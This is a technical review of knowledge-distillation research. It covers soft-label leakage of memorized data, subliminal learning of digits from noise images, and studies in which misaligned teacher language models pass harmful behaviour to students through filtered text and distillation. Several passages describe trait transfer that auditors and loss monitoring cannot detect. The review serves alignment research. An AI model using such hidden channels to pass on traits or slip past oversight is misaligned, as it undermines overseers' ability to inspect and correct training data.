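Labels can take up far more storage than images. In some large-scale methods, the student sees a differently cropped and blended version of each image in every epoch, and the dataset includes a separate soft label for each version. For ImageNet at 200 images per class, 300 labels per image and 1,000 numbers per label make 60 billion numbers, or about 120 GB at two bytes each. In *Are Large-scale Soft Labels Necessary for Large-scale Dataset Distillation?*, Xiao and He (2024) report an actual figure of 113 GB and find that labels can take over 30 times as much storage as the condensed images, so the images may be only about 3% of the data. Most of the labels were redundant, however. After making the synthetic images more varied, Xiao and He discarded labels at random until 2.8 GB remained, and accuracy still improved by 2.6%.

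### One photograph, a thousand classes

In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) made all the inputs from a single photograph of a detailed city scene. They cut it into many small pieces, which they rotated, sheared, recoloured and blended. A student with random starting weights learned to match a teacher's probabilities for each piece. On ImageNet the student reached 69.0% accuracy, against 69.5% for its teacher, although almost none of the 1,000 classes appear in the photograph. One of the student's units even responded most strongly to panda-like images.

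When the student received only the teacher's top class for each piece, accuracy fell to 43.8%. Because the inputs were the same, the drop measures how much the rest of the probability vector contributed. Still, 43.8% is high for a student trained with hard labels on fragments of one scene. Over enough pieces, even the teacher's top classes reveal a good deal about how it divides up images.

The choice of photograph also mattered. With the same teacher and 30 epochs of training, students reached 52.2% accuracy with the city scene and 40.0% with a picture of a bridge, while students trained on random noise did no better than chance. Asano and Saeed found on a smaller dataset that accuracy roughly tracked the amount of detail in the picture. So the inputs had to be varied enough to produce informative outputs from the teacher, but they did not need to show the classes.

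### Recovering labels that a teacher has memorized

In all these experiments, the student might be learning something general about images, such as the resemblance between dogs and wolves. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, removed that possibility. They scattered points on a plane and randomly assigned one of three labels to each point. No rule connects a point to its label, so a network can get the labels right only by memorizing them.

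In the experiment, a teacher trains on all the points until it gets every label right. The researchers then set aside 40% of the points and train two students on the other 60%, one with the true labels and one with the teacher's soft labels. They test both students on the points set aside.

On the held-out points, the student trained on hard labels scored about 30%, roughly what guessing would give, while the student trained on soft labels scored about 50%. Both students trained on the same remaining points, and neither had seen the held-out points or their labels. The teacher had been trained on all the points, and to fit their random labels it had to bend the boundaries between its classes around every one. Its probabilities at the remaining points depend on where those boundaries lie, so they give the student some information about the held-out points.

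Behrens and Zdeborová got a larger effect with 20 classes. They also tried GPT-2, an early language model, on 6,000 strings of three random numbers, each randomly assigned one of 1,000 class labels.

| Task | Share of items the student received | Accuracy on the rest without soft labels | Accuracy on the rest with soft labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points, 3 classes | 60% | about 30% | about 50% |
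| Points, 20 classes | 60% | about 6% | about 66% |
| Number strings, 1,000 classes | 20% | 0.1% (guessing) | 21.3% |
| Number strings, 1,000 classes | 50% | 0.1% (guessing) | 52.4% |
| Number strings, 1,000 classes | 80% | 0.1% (guessing) | 65.2% |

The GPT-2 teacher and students had the same architecture and started from a pretrained model, which may have made the transfer easier. *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* (Behrens, 2025) found the same kind of leak with randomized real-world data. The leak also appeared when the targets were similarities between the teacher's internal representations instead of logits.

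### When the student recovers the whole teacher

For a linear model with two classes, one can calculate how many soft labels a student needs. The teacher has $d$ weights, $w$, and its logit for an item $x$ is $w \cdot x$. Suppose it has memorized $n$ items and the student receives the logits for a fraction $\rho$ of them. The student then has $\rho n$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns:

$$w \cdot x_\mu = z_\mu, \qquad \mu = 1, \dots, \rho n$$

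Once there are at least as many equations as unknowns, the student can solve for the teacher's weights exactly. For random inputs this happens when

$$\frac{n}{d} \geq \frac{1}{\rho}$$

From then on the student agrees with the teacher on every possible input, including the memorized items it never received. A hard label gives only the sign of $w \cdot x_\mu$, which narrows down the weights but doesn't determine them.

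A linear model can memorize random labels for at most about $2d$ items, so complete recovery of memorized data requires $1/\rho$ to be below 2. The student must therefore receive more than half of the items. With $d = 1{,}600$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the formula puts the threshold at 2,000 items. In Behrens and Zdeborová's test with these values, the student passed 99% accuracy on the withheld fifth at about 2,016 items.

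In the experiments, the number of items needed for recovery stayed roughly the same as the number of classes grew. More classes mean more weights to recover, but each soft label also becomes longer and supplies more equations.

Networks with a hidden layer behave less smoothly. With 100 classes and enough data, a student at first fits its soft labels imperfectly and does only moderately well on the withheld items. Partway through training, its accuracy on both jumps to 100% at the same time. Behrens and Zdeborová interpret this as a switch from memorizing the individual soft labels to reproducing the teacher's function. Setting even the smallest of the 100 probabilities to zero seriously hurt the student's performance in settings where it would otherwise have recovered the teacher. On TinyImageNet, by contrast, Qin and colleagues found that the highest probabilities carried the useful structure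 and the rest were mostly noise, which fits the earlier results from language models with truncated targets.

### What temperature changes

The linear calculation assumes that the student receives logits. When it receives probabilities instead, leakage depends on the temperature. Leakage is greatest at intermediate temperatures, because a soft label becomes a hard label when the temperature is near zero, and all the probabilities approach equality when it is very high.

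In modular addition, the model adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so there are 12,769 possible questions. Small transformers often memorize their training questions long before they learn the rule. Behrens and Zdeborová trained a teacher on 30% of the questions and saved it at three points: when it had memorized them but had learned almost nothing of the rule, when it had begun to generalize slightly, and when it answered every question correctly. They then trained students on the teacher's soft labels for some of its training questions.

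With the first teacher and a temperature of 10, students did better on questions that the teacher had memorized but that were withheld from them than on questions new to both. Given a large enough share of the soft labels, they got all the memorized questions right. The teacher had not found the rule, so it did poorly on the new questions. The students did not find it either, and only approached the teacher's accuracy on those questions even after training five times as long.

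At a temperature of 0.1, the choice of teacher made no difference. Students given enough questions eventually found the rule themselves, and so outperformed a teacher that had not. When the teacher knew the rule, the high temperature was better because students needed fewer questions and generalized almost immediately. Raising the temperature to make distillation more efficient therefore also makes the student more like its particular teacher, including that teacher's faults.

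### Leakage outside artificial data

The conditions in these experiments favour leakage. The data is synthetic, the models are small, and the student usually has the teacher's architecture and receives complete soft labels for a large share of what the teacher memorized.

Evidence from more ordinary tasks suggests that students inherit less from their teachers. In *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether teachers that had trained on the test data would pass their unfair advantage to students through distillation. In classification tasks they mostly did not, apart from rare cases where some of the advantage remained on particular benchmarks. The drop in memorization that Borkar and colleagues measured in distilled language models held across three model families.

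These findings are compatible with a real leak. When Luo and colleagues made the training data progressively less like the test data on two benchmarks with negligible leakage, leakage grew. One plausible reason is that when the two sets are similar, a student with an uncontaminated teacher already gets most test items right, so a contaminated teacher can add little. Random labels are the opposite extreme, where a student with an uncontaminated teacher can only guess. Leakage should then matter most for isolated facts that nothing else in the training data would predict, such as a private detail about one person. The later conference version of *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* raises the privacy concern that a student may learn about a sensitive record even when that record is kept out of its training data.

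### Habits that no label names

In the experiments so far, the students gained skills or facts, and accuracy on these is not a disposition. In the tests on missing classes and memorized labels, the soft label even had an entry for the answer.

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, came closer by measuring behaviours that no entry in the labels describes, such as giving the same answer when an image's colours change. They trained a teacher to do this using ImageNet photographs with randomly altered colours, then trained students on photographs without these alterations. A student without a teacher gave the same answer before and after a colour change for 71.3% of test images. A student also trained to match the teacher's probabilities did so for 82.1%, about halfway to the teacher's 92.5%. Students of a teacher without the colour training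 did considerably worse on this test, so a general benefit of distillation cannot be the whole explanation.

Distilled students also picked up some of their teacher's weaknesses. Ojha and colleagues made adversarial images, which contain small alterations designed to make a particular network fail. Of the images that fooled the teacher, 44.2% also fooled an independent student, while 48% to 52% fooled distilled students. In a control with another pair of networks, images designed against an unrelated network fooled distilled and independent students about equally often. The distilled students had therefore inherited weaknesses specific to their teacher rather than becoming easier to fool in general. The paper also reports that an otherwise fair student can inherit bias from an unfair teacher, which is closer to what an overseer would worry about.

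None of these habits is a goal or a preference. The effects were also partial and depended on the architecture. When the teacher was a transformer and the student was a convolutional network, which processes images quite differently, adversarial images fooled the distilled student no more often than the independent one, and insensitivity to colour transferred less strongly.

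## Learning digits from noise images and outputs that name no digit

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. They then trained a second network on images of random noise, using as targets only the first network's outputs that did not represent any digit. The second network still learned to recognize digits. This is the simplest known case of subliminal learning, and several groups have since repeated and analyzed it.

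### The experiment

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran the experiment with 100 random seeds. Their network takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, has two hidden layers of 256 units, and produces 13 outputs. Ten are logits for the digits. The other three have no meaning, and no digit label ever refers to them. The procedure is:

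1. Make two copies of the network with the same random weights.
2. Train one copy, the teacher, on 50,000 labelled digits, with a loss that covers only the ten digit outputs.
3. Feed the teacher 60,000 images of random pixels and record its three extra outputs.
4. Train the other copy, the student, to match those three outputs on the same noise.
5. Test the student on 10,000 real digits, using its ten digit outputs.

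The teacher's extra outputs change in step 2 even though the loss does not include them, because they depend on the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. In step 4, training the student to match the extra outputs changes its hidden layers, which also changes its digit outputs.

The students averaged 55.28% accuracy, while guessing would give 10%. The standard deviation was 10.48 points, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original experiment, which also had three extra outputs, reached just over 50%. Someone auditing this training set would find random pixels in the inputs and three unlabelled numbers per image in the targets.

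### Why matching meaningless outputs helps

A network with a single hidden weight $w$ shows the mechanism. For an input $x$, its digit output is $awx$ and its extra output is $bwx$, where $a$ and $b$ are fixed output weights. Suppose digit training has raised the teacher's $w$ from 1 to 1.5, and the teacher's $b$ is 0.3. On a noise input $x = 2$, the teacher's extra output is 0.9. A student trained to match this output changes its own $w$ by $\eta\,(0.9 - bwx)\,bx$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

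| Student's $w$ | Student's $b$ | Student's extra output | Change in $w$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | $+0.18\,\eta$, towards 1.5 |
| −1 | 0.3 | −0.6 | $+0.90\,\eta$, towards 1.5 |
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.6 | $-0.90\,\eta$, away from 1.5 |

The student in the first row shares the teacher's starting weights. Its update contains $b$ twice, once in the gap between the two outputs and once in the direction of the correction, so the sign of $b$ cancels. If both networks had $b = -0.3$, the change would still be $+0.18\,\eta$. The sign of $x$ cancels in the same way, so the input can be noise.

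The general argument has the same structure. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights after digit training. Let $h(x)$ be the extra outputs at the start and $J(x)$ their Jacobian. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's extra outputs on a noise image are approximately $h(x) + J(x)\Delta$. The student's are still $h(x)$, so the gap is $J(x)\Delta$. With a squared-error loss, the student's first step is the learning rate times

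$$J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta$$

The inner product of this direction with the teacher's own shift is

$$\Delta^\top J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta = |J(x)\Delta|^2 \geq 0$$

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. It is zero only if digit training left the extra outputs on that image unchanged. (With a KL loss, as in Kitkana and Arora's experiment, the squared length becomes the variance of the entries of $J(x)\Delta$ under the student's probabilities, which can't be negative either.)

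Getting closer to the teacher's weights is not the same as getting better at digits. To connect the two, suppose the teacher took one gradient step on its digit loss $L$, so that $\Delta = -\eta_T \nabla L(\theta_0)$. The student's first step then changes its own digit loss by approximately

$$\nabla L(\theta_0)^\top \, \eta J(x)^\top J(x)\Delta = -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\,|J(x)\Delta|^2 \leq 0$$

To first order, then, matching the extra outputs on any image whatsoever lowers the loss on digits or leaves it alone.

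### Where the argument stops applying

The guarantee depends on a shared start, a small shift and a single step. If the student's starting weights differ from the teacher's by $D$, the gap between their extra outputs reflects $\Delta - D$ instead of $\Delta$, even where the linear approximation still holds. The inner product of the student's step with $\Delta$ becomes $|J\Delta|^2 - (J\Delta)^\top(JD)$, which can have either sign because $D$ is random and unrelated to digits.

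Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, using a network with 20 extra outputs and one hidden layer of 100 units.

| Condition | Accuracy on digits |
| --- | --- |
| Same start, trained on noise | 75.16% |
| No training | 8.37% |
| Different start, trained on noise | 9.52% |
| Same start, hidden layer frozen | 8.37% |
| Same start, output weights frozen | 73.11% |

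The result with a frozen hidden layer was inevitable, because training had changed nothing that affects the digit outputs. The comparison between the student that shared its teacher's starting weights and the one that did not is more informative. Both had a teacher with about 96% accuracy, but only the first learned anything about digits. What a set of targets teaches therefore depends on the student's starting weights, which cannot be determined from the inputs or the targets. *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023) had already found a similar dependence when students learned useful features from an untrained teacher. The closeness of their starting weights to the teacher's was crucial there too.

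If the shift is large, $J\Delta$ no longer describes how the teacher's outputs changed, and the sign of the inner product is not guaranteed. After one step, the student's weights, Jacobian and digit gradient have all changed. Real runs break both conditions, since with Kitkana and Arora's batch size the teacher takes about 250 steps and the student about 300.

Another, less explicit assumption is that the student uses plain gradient descent. Kitkana and Arora used Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step separately for each weight, and rescaling can turn a positive inner product negative. This difference matters little to whether the effect occurs, since Blank and colleagues also obtained it with plain stochastic gradient descent. When they trained only the biases, which are constants added to each unit, accuracy stayed near 10%. The student therefore has to change how its units respond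 to the image, not just shift them by a constant.

### Removing the helpful part of each update

To test whether the first-order effect survives hundreds of steps, Kitkana and Arora compared two gradients at every step: the gradient of the student's matching loss on noise, $g_{\text{distill}}$, and the gradient of its loss on real digits, $g_{\text{trait}}$. They used the digit gradient only for measurement, never to train the student.

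The inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but the average cosine between the gradients was only 0.0075. Two random directions in the space of this network's roughly 270,000 weights typically have a cosine of around 0.002 in magnitude, positive as often as negative. So the gradients were nearly perpendicular, with a small bias in the helpful direction. The bias was largest early in training, when the digit loss was also falling fastest.

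To find out whether such a small overlap could be responsible for the learning, they removed it. Whenever the inner product was positive, they replaced the student's gradient with

$$\tilde g = g_{\text{distill}} - \frac{g_{\text{distill}}^\top g_{\text{trait}}}{|g_{\text{trait}}|^2}\, g_{\text{trait}}$$

which is perpendicular to the digit gradient. Accuracy on digits fell from 55.28% to 10.14%, while the curves for the matching loss looked identical. This makes sense because the projection multiplies the first-order progress on matching by $1 - \cos^2\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. At the average cosine, that costs about 0.006% of the progress. A developer who monitored only how well the student matched its teacher could not have told the two runs apart.

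The test is slightly biased against the student because it removes the overlap on steps where it helps but leaves it on steps where it hurts. The digit loss did rise during these runs. Removing the overlap in both cases would have been a cleaner test of whether anything else contributes. Still, the student's accuracy probably would not have dropped all the way to chance if most of its learning came from some other route.

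Removing the overlap is an effective defence only if the developer already knows which trait to look for and has data that measures it. Computing $g_{\text{trait}}$ took 10,000 labelled digits. (*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) proposes a screen to run before training, for a controlled setting.) Kitkana and Arora also tried liminal training, a defence that doesn't require knowing the trait. It penalizes the student for moving its extra outputs away from those of the starting network. The penalty stays at full strength for the first epoch, then fades to zero. It reduced the early overlap, but students still reached 48.97% because digit learning sped up as the penalty faded.

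### The kernel account

Li and colleagues study the same effect through the student's outputs instead of its weights. They aim to explain why the number of extra outputs and the type of noise matter, which the inequality alone does not show.

Let $g(x)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer, and let $W_z$ and $W_h$ be the weights that turn them into digit outputs and extra outputs. A kernel is a function that measures how strongly training on one input affects the network at another. Here the kernel is $G = J_g(x_o)\,J_g(x_u)^\top$, where $J_g$ is the Jacobian of the hidden activations, $x_o$ is a real digit and $x_u$ is a noise image. If the teacher takes one step on the digit and the student takes one step on the noise, the student's digit logits change by

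$$\Delta z(x_o) \approx -\eta\,\eta_T \; W_z\, G\, W_h^\top \; W_h\, G^\top W_z^\top \; \nabla_z \ell$$

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The teacher's error on the digit, $\nabla_z \ell$, passes back through the digit weights into the hidden layer. The kernel turns the resulting change into a change on the noise image, and $W_h$ turns that into a change in the extra outputs. The student then follows the same route backward, from the extra outputs to its own digit outputs. With $M = W_z G W_h^\top$, the product of all these steps is $MM^\top$, which can shrink or distort the correction but cannot reverse it. This is the earlier inequality, because $M^\top \nabla_z \ell$ is proportional to $J\Delta$.

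The factor $W_h^\top W_h$ has a rank no higher than the number of extra outputs, so it preserves at most that many independent directions. Li and colleagues therefore expected few extra outputs to limit learning. Accuracy did rise steeply between one and ten outputs, but it levelled off somewhere between five and ten, even though the hidden layer has 100 dimensions. The limit applies to each noise image separately, and each image has a different kernel. Even one extra output can therefore reveal new directions as the images accumulate, much as each soft label in the memorization experiments gave the linear student another equation for its teacher's weights. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) reached about 83% accuracy with a single extra output and very many noise images. With only 1,000 noise images per epoch, accuracy stopped rising at about 29% as outputs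 were added.

The kernel also has to be nonzero, so the input must activate parts of the network that matter for digits. Of the inputs Li and colleagues compared, uniform and Gaussian noise worked best. Real MNIST digits did worse, and shuffled digits or a constant grey image did worse still. They attribute this to noise activating more of the hidden layer's directions. An auditor would find this result strange, because real digits look the most relevant to the trait but transmitted it less well than noise.

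For longer training, Li and colleagues split the change in the student's logits on a digit image into three terms. The first comes from the teacher's training steps on that same image and keeps the form $MM^\top$. The second comes from the Jacobian drifting during training, and the third from the teacher's steps on all other images. They treat the last two as noise that averages out while the first accumulates. This matches the weak but persistent overlap that Kitkana and Arora measured, but it doesn't explain the accuracy figures. Those are for test digits, which the teacher never trained on, so the first term is zero for all of them. Whatever the student gains on a test digit must come from the teacher's steps on other images, presumably those that resemble it. Explaining the gain requires an argument for why these contributions help on balance, which they can't do if they are zero-mean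 noise.

### Recovering the teacher's change

If the student moves along the teacher's shift, its skill should be limited by how much of that shift it can copy. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the newest replication, tested this in eight teacher–student pairs by restricting the student's change in each weight matrix to a chosen rank. With enough noise images, the student's accuracy rose until about rank 16 and then levelled off. Up to that point, it tracked the accuracy of a network given only the same number of the largest components of the teacher's change.

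They then restricted the teacher instead, limiting its change to rank $\rho$. Student accuracy stopped improving once the student's own rank reached roughly $\rho$. A student with far more capacity than it needed did worse unless it got more noise images or more steps. Feng and colleagues suggest that it uses the spare capacity to fit the particular noise images in ways unrelated to the teacher. Together these results are better evidence for the weight-space picture than accuracy alone, because if the student had learned its own way of recognizing digits, its accuracy would not be expected to level off at the teacher's rank.

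### Which weights have to match

Li and colleagues call a shared initialization a strict prerequisite. But their test changed all of the network's initial weights at once, so it cannot show which ones mattered. Brockers and colleagues gave new random weights to one part of the student at a time and averaged the results over 20 seeds.

| Part of the student with new random weights | Effect |
| --- | --- |
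| One or both hidden layers | Less learning, but it returns with enough extra outputs |
| Weights to the extra outputs | Learning mostly disappears |
| Weights to the digit outputs | Accuracy at chance for any number of extra outputs |

The one-weight network behaves the same way. A student that started at $w = -1$ still moved towards the teacher if it had the same $b$, but moved away if it had the opposite $b$. If its $a$ had the wrong sign, even a perfect copy of the teacher's $w$ would give the wrong digit output.

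When the hidden layers differ, the first-order argument no longer explains the learning, because the student does not begin near its teacher. Brockers and colleagues argue instead that the extra outputs are projections of the teacher's last hidden layer, so a student that matches them on enough noise must reproduce that layer along those projections. With $m$ extra outputs and a hidden layer of $d$ units, the projections capture about $m/d$ of the signal that separates the digits. For $m = 10$ and $d = 256$ that is only 4%, which explains why students without a shared start need many more outputs.

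The student can learn this way with a different architecture from the teacher's. Students with one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher also learned. So did a convolutional network, but it needed noise that was spatially smooth rather than independent at each pixel. The student's capacity had to roughly match the teacher's. A student that was too narrow could not reproduce the extra outputs, and one that was too wide fitted the noise images without generalizing to digits.

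The digit weights are a stricter requirement because the student's training cannot repair them. Random digit weights are as likely to assign the student's features to one digit as to another, so accuracy averages 10% over many draws. A single draw can exceed 20% by luck, which is a good reason to distrust single-seed experiments of this kind. The student's digit weights also never receive the changes that training makes to the teacher's. They remain compatible only because those changes mostly lengthen the teacher's weights and barely rotate them.

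Mismatched weights to the extra outputs do less harm, since the student can partly correct them during training. Adding random noise to these weights reduces the expected cosine between the student's and the teacher's changes by a factor of at least $\sqrt{1 + r^2}$ at the start of training, where $r$ is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to that of the original weights. The formula holds only for small $r$. In the experiments, the first hidden layer followed it closely, while the second lost its alignment sooner.

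Sharing every starting weight is not always enough either. Brockers and colleagues widened the last hidden layer up to 10,000 units, with teacher and student starting out identical. As the layer widened, the teacher stayed accurate, but the student's accuracy rose and then collapsed. In very wide layers, noisy gradients rotate the weights leading to the student's extra outputs away from the teacher's, and freezing those weights made the decline much slower. Transfer was also worse on harder tasks. As the number of handwritten characters to distinguish rose to 47, the student's accuracy fell much faster than the teacher's.

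In small networks, then, transfer depends on compatible output weights. Starting from the same weights is the easiest way to get them, and also helps a lot in its own right. A language model has no separate set of meaningless outputs, since the same vocabulary layer produces both the tokens in its training data and the tokens that express a preference. Brockers and colleagues expect their account to extend to language models but did not test it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo found some transfer between language models with different starting weights, though far weaker than between identical ones.

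## Teacher probabilities or training text: which decides what a language model inherits

When a language model trains on text that its teacher wrote, the teacher supplies both the inputs and the targets, so the student could pick up a trait from either. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the two by having one model write the text and another supply the probabilities. The student's misalignment followed the model that supplied the probabilities, and the choice of questions strongly affected how much misalignment the student picked up.

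### How the teachers became misaligned

The experiments rely on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful answer also starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Askin and colleagues generated questions from three domains (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Each of the 12 combinations had 4,100 training questions, each with a safe answer and a harmful one. Harmful medical advice might encourage someone to stop taking prescribed medication without seeing a doctor, and harmful tutoring might give a confident but distorted explanation that leaves out the risks. The researchers made a teacher by fine-tuning an ordinary chat model on the harmful answers from one combination.

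The student was the same chat model without that fine-tuning. It learned from the teacher on 240 harmless questions covering 29 topics. The teacher answered each question five times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (whether it was safe, truthful and helpful) and for coherence. Askin and colleagues kept only answers that scored at least 60 on both. After training, Gemini also scored the student's answers to held-out questions, 400 for each combination. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which kept garbled text out of the count.

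All these figures therefore depend on an automated judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rescored a sample of answers from related experiments, its alignment scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.87, so the broad comparisons probably do not depend on the choice of judge. The filter is a bigger worry, because an answer with an alignment score of 65 may still contain slightly bad advice, and a student could learn from the advice itself.

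### Three losses

For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, let $q$ be the teacher's probabilities and $p$ the student's. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text uses each token as a hard label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q} \sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Off-policy distillation uses the same filtered text but replaces each hard label with the teacher's full distribution:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \parallel p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

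The on-policy loss needs only the teacher's probability for each token that the student wrote:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p} \sum_t \ln \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each term here is the negative of the earlier signal $r_t$. The off-policy loss is a forward KL divergence, and the on-policy loss is, on average, a reverse KL divergence. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes the same distinction in a theoretical comparison of the two methods.

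### What each method passed on

For Llama-3.1-8B, Askin and colleagues used four teachers, each trained on either advice or critique in either medicine or sport, and tested the students on all four combinations. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers did so 83.3% of the time. The researchers also repeated the training with mathematics problems instead of the harmless questions.

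| Training method | Misaligned answers after training on general questions | Misaligned answers after training on mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

With the general questions, fine-tuning on filtered text passed on 66% of the teachers' added misalignment, which is $(57.6 - 6.7)/(83.3 - 6.7)$. On-policy distillation passed on 79% and off-policy distillation 85%.

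Sampling noise probably explains part of why the teacher's probabilities would pass on more than text sampled from them, since there were at most 1,200 answers. The filter may also matter, because removing the answers that the judge scored badly means the hard labels no longer match the soft targets on average. The invented teacher from earlier begins its answer to "Is my plan good?" with "It" half the time and with "Yes" 45% of the time. If the filter discards every answer beginning with "Yes", the remaining hard labels never train the student towards "Yes", but the soft target at that position still gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45.

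Averages over all 12 teachers and all 12 kinds of test question are lower, partly because the summarization teachers themselves gave misaligned answers only 20% to 24% of the time.

| Model | Teachers | Teacher's text | On-policy | Off-policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 36.0% |

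In all three models, distillation led to misaligned answers about 10 to 13 percentage points more often than fine-tuning on text. The paper's tables differ by a few points, so it is less clear whether on-policy or off-policy distillation transfers more misalignment. Its epoch-by-epoch results for Llama end at 33.5% for text, 42.2% for on-policy distillation and 43.5% for off-policy distillation, while another table ranks on-policy above off-policy. Askin and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for each method and reported the best runs, so a developer who picked a learning rate for other reasons might see less transfer.

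The on-policy result is the most surprising of the three, because the student never trains on text the teacher wrote and receives only one number per token. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation also passes on harmless preferences. They fine-tuned Pythia-160M on synthetic documents that presented some animal as people's favourite, then used it as the teacher for a student that wrote continuations of ordinary text. They screened out any text that mentioned the animal, but the students still came to prefer it more than students whose teacher had trained on documents without animals. These students received a richer signal than Askin and colleagues' did, because Tang and colleagues computed the reverse KL divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of estimating it from the sampled token. A few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that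 20,000 did.

The strength of a teacher's preference imperfectly predicts how much of it students acquire. When Tang and colleagues put the statements about the animal at the start of each synthetic document instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased, but its students acquired much less of the preference.

### Why mathematics transmits less

Training on mathematics cut the rate of misaligned answers by more than half with every method, even though it involved about twice as many training steps and longer answers. The update rule derived earlier may explain this. The student starts as the model the teacher was before its harmful fine-tuning, so at first $q - p$ is the change that fine-tuning made to the probabilities in that context. A teacher trained to give reckless medical advice probably continues an algebra solution much as it did before that training, so $q - p$ and the update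 are both small. Askin and colleagues similarly suggest that mathematics gives the teacher fewer opportunities to express misalignment.

Even so, students trained only on mathematics gave misaligned answers to questions about medicine and sport about four times as often as the original model. Bad advice is hard to hide in an algebra solution, so these students are less likely to have learned their misalignment from the content of the text. Askin and colleagues also ran off-policy distillation on 2,000 of the problems, once with the teacher's own answers and once with the dataset's reference solutions. Transfer was only somewhat lower with the reference solutions, which the misaligned teacher did not write.

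### Swapping the teacher and the author

The most direct test uses two misaligned models made from Qwen3-14B, one trained on harmful medical tutoring and the other on harmful sports summaries. Both models answered the same 240 harmless questions. Each model was the teacher for two students, one trained on its own answers and one trained on the other model's answers, which gives four students in total. The table shows how often each student gave misaligned answers, averaged over four kinds of test question.

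| Source of the probabilities | Answers by the medical-tutoring model | Answers by the sports-summary model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical-tutoring model | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Sports-summary model | 12.8% | 16.4% |

Askin and colleagues swap only the answers, which they call "data", and keep the questions the same. In these off-policy runs the answers serve only as inputs, because the teacher supplies all the targets. The columns therefore compare inputs, and the rows compare sources of targets.

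Replacing the sports-summary teacher with the medical-tutoring teacher raises misalignment by an average of

$$\frac{(52.8 - 12.8) + (51.7 - 16.4)}{2} = 37.65 \text{ points}$$

The same replacement for the author of the answers changes it by

$$\frac{(52.8 - 51.7) + (12.8 - 16.4)}{2} = -1.25 \text{ points}$$

The two students in the right-hand column trained on answers from the same source, but one gave misaligned answers three times as often as the other, a difference nobody could have predicted by reading the training answers.

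Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher sets the direction of transfer and the data control the amount. These averages alone do not prove that, because the teachers differ in strength as well as direction. Across all tests, Qwen's tutoring teachers gave misaligned answers 71.4% of the time and its summarization teachers only 20.4%, so the teacher affects the amount too.

Evidence about direction has to come from results on each kind of question. The clearest comes from a pair of Llama teachers, because their students were more similar in overall misalignment (41% to 52%). Each student did worst on the task its teacher had been trained to do badly, even when the other teacher had written the text. Students of the medical-advice teacher gave misaligned medical advice 85.8% of the time, whichever teacher wrote the answers, and misaligned finance critiques about 42% of the time. Students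 of the finance-critique teacher gave misaligned medical advice 31% to 36% of the time and misaligned finance critiques 54% to 66% of the time.

The paper reports five such swaps. The next table gives the average size of the change on a single kind of test question, ignoring whether the rate went up or down.

| Model | Pair of misaligned models | Change from swapping the teacher | Change from swapping the author |
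| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | Medical tutoring, sports summaries | 38 points | 3 points |
| Qwen3-14B | Medical tutoring, medical advice | 18 points | 3 points |
| Qwen3-14B | Medical tutoring, finance tutoring | 14 points | 3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical advice, finance critique | 24 points | 4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical advice, medical summaries | 35 points | 4 points |

Each rate is based on about 400 scored answers, so random variation alone would produce average differences of 2 to 3 points. Which model wrote the text therefore had little effect beyond noise in most of these comparisons. In at least one exception, students of the finance-critique teacher gave misaligned finance critiques 65.5% of the time when that teacher had also written the text, and 54.2% when the medical-advice model had written it.

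But this test favored the teacher, because both authors answered the same questions and their answers passed the same filter, so the two sets of text may have differed very little. Changing the questions had a much larger effect. Switching from general questions to mathematics reduced misalignment under off-policy distillation by 39.7 points, about as much as the largest teacher swap. The claim that data control the amount of misalignment rests mainly on that comparison.

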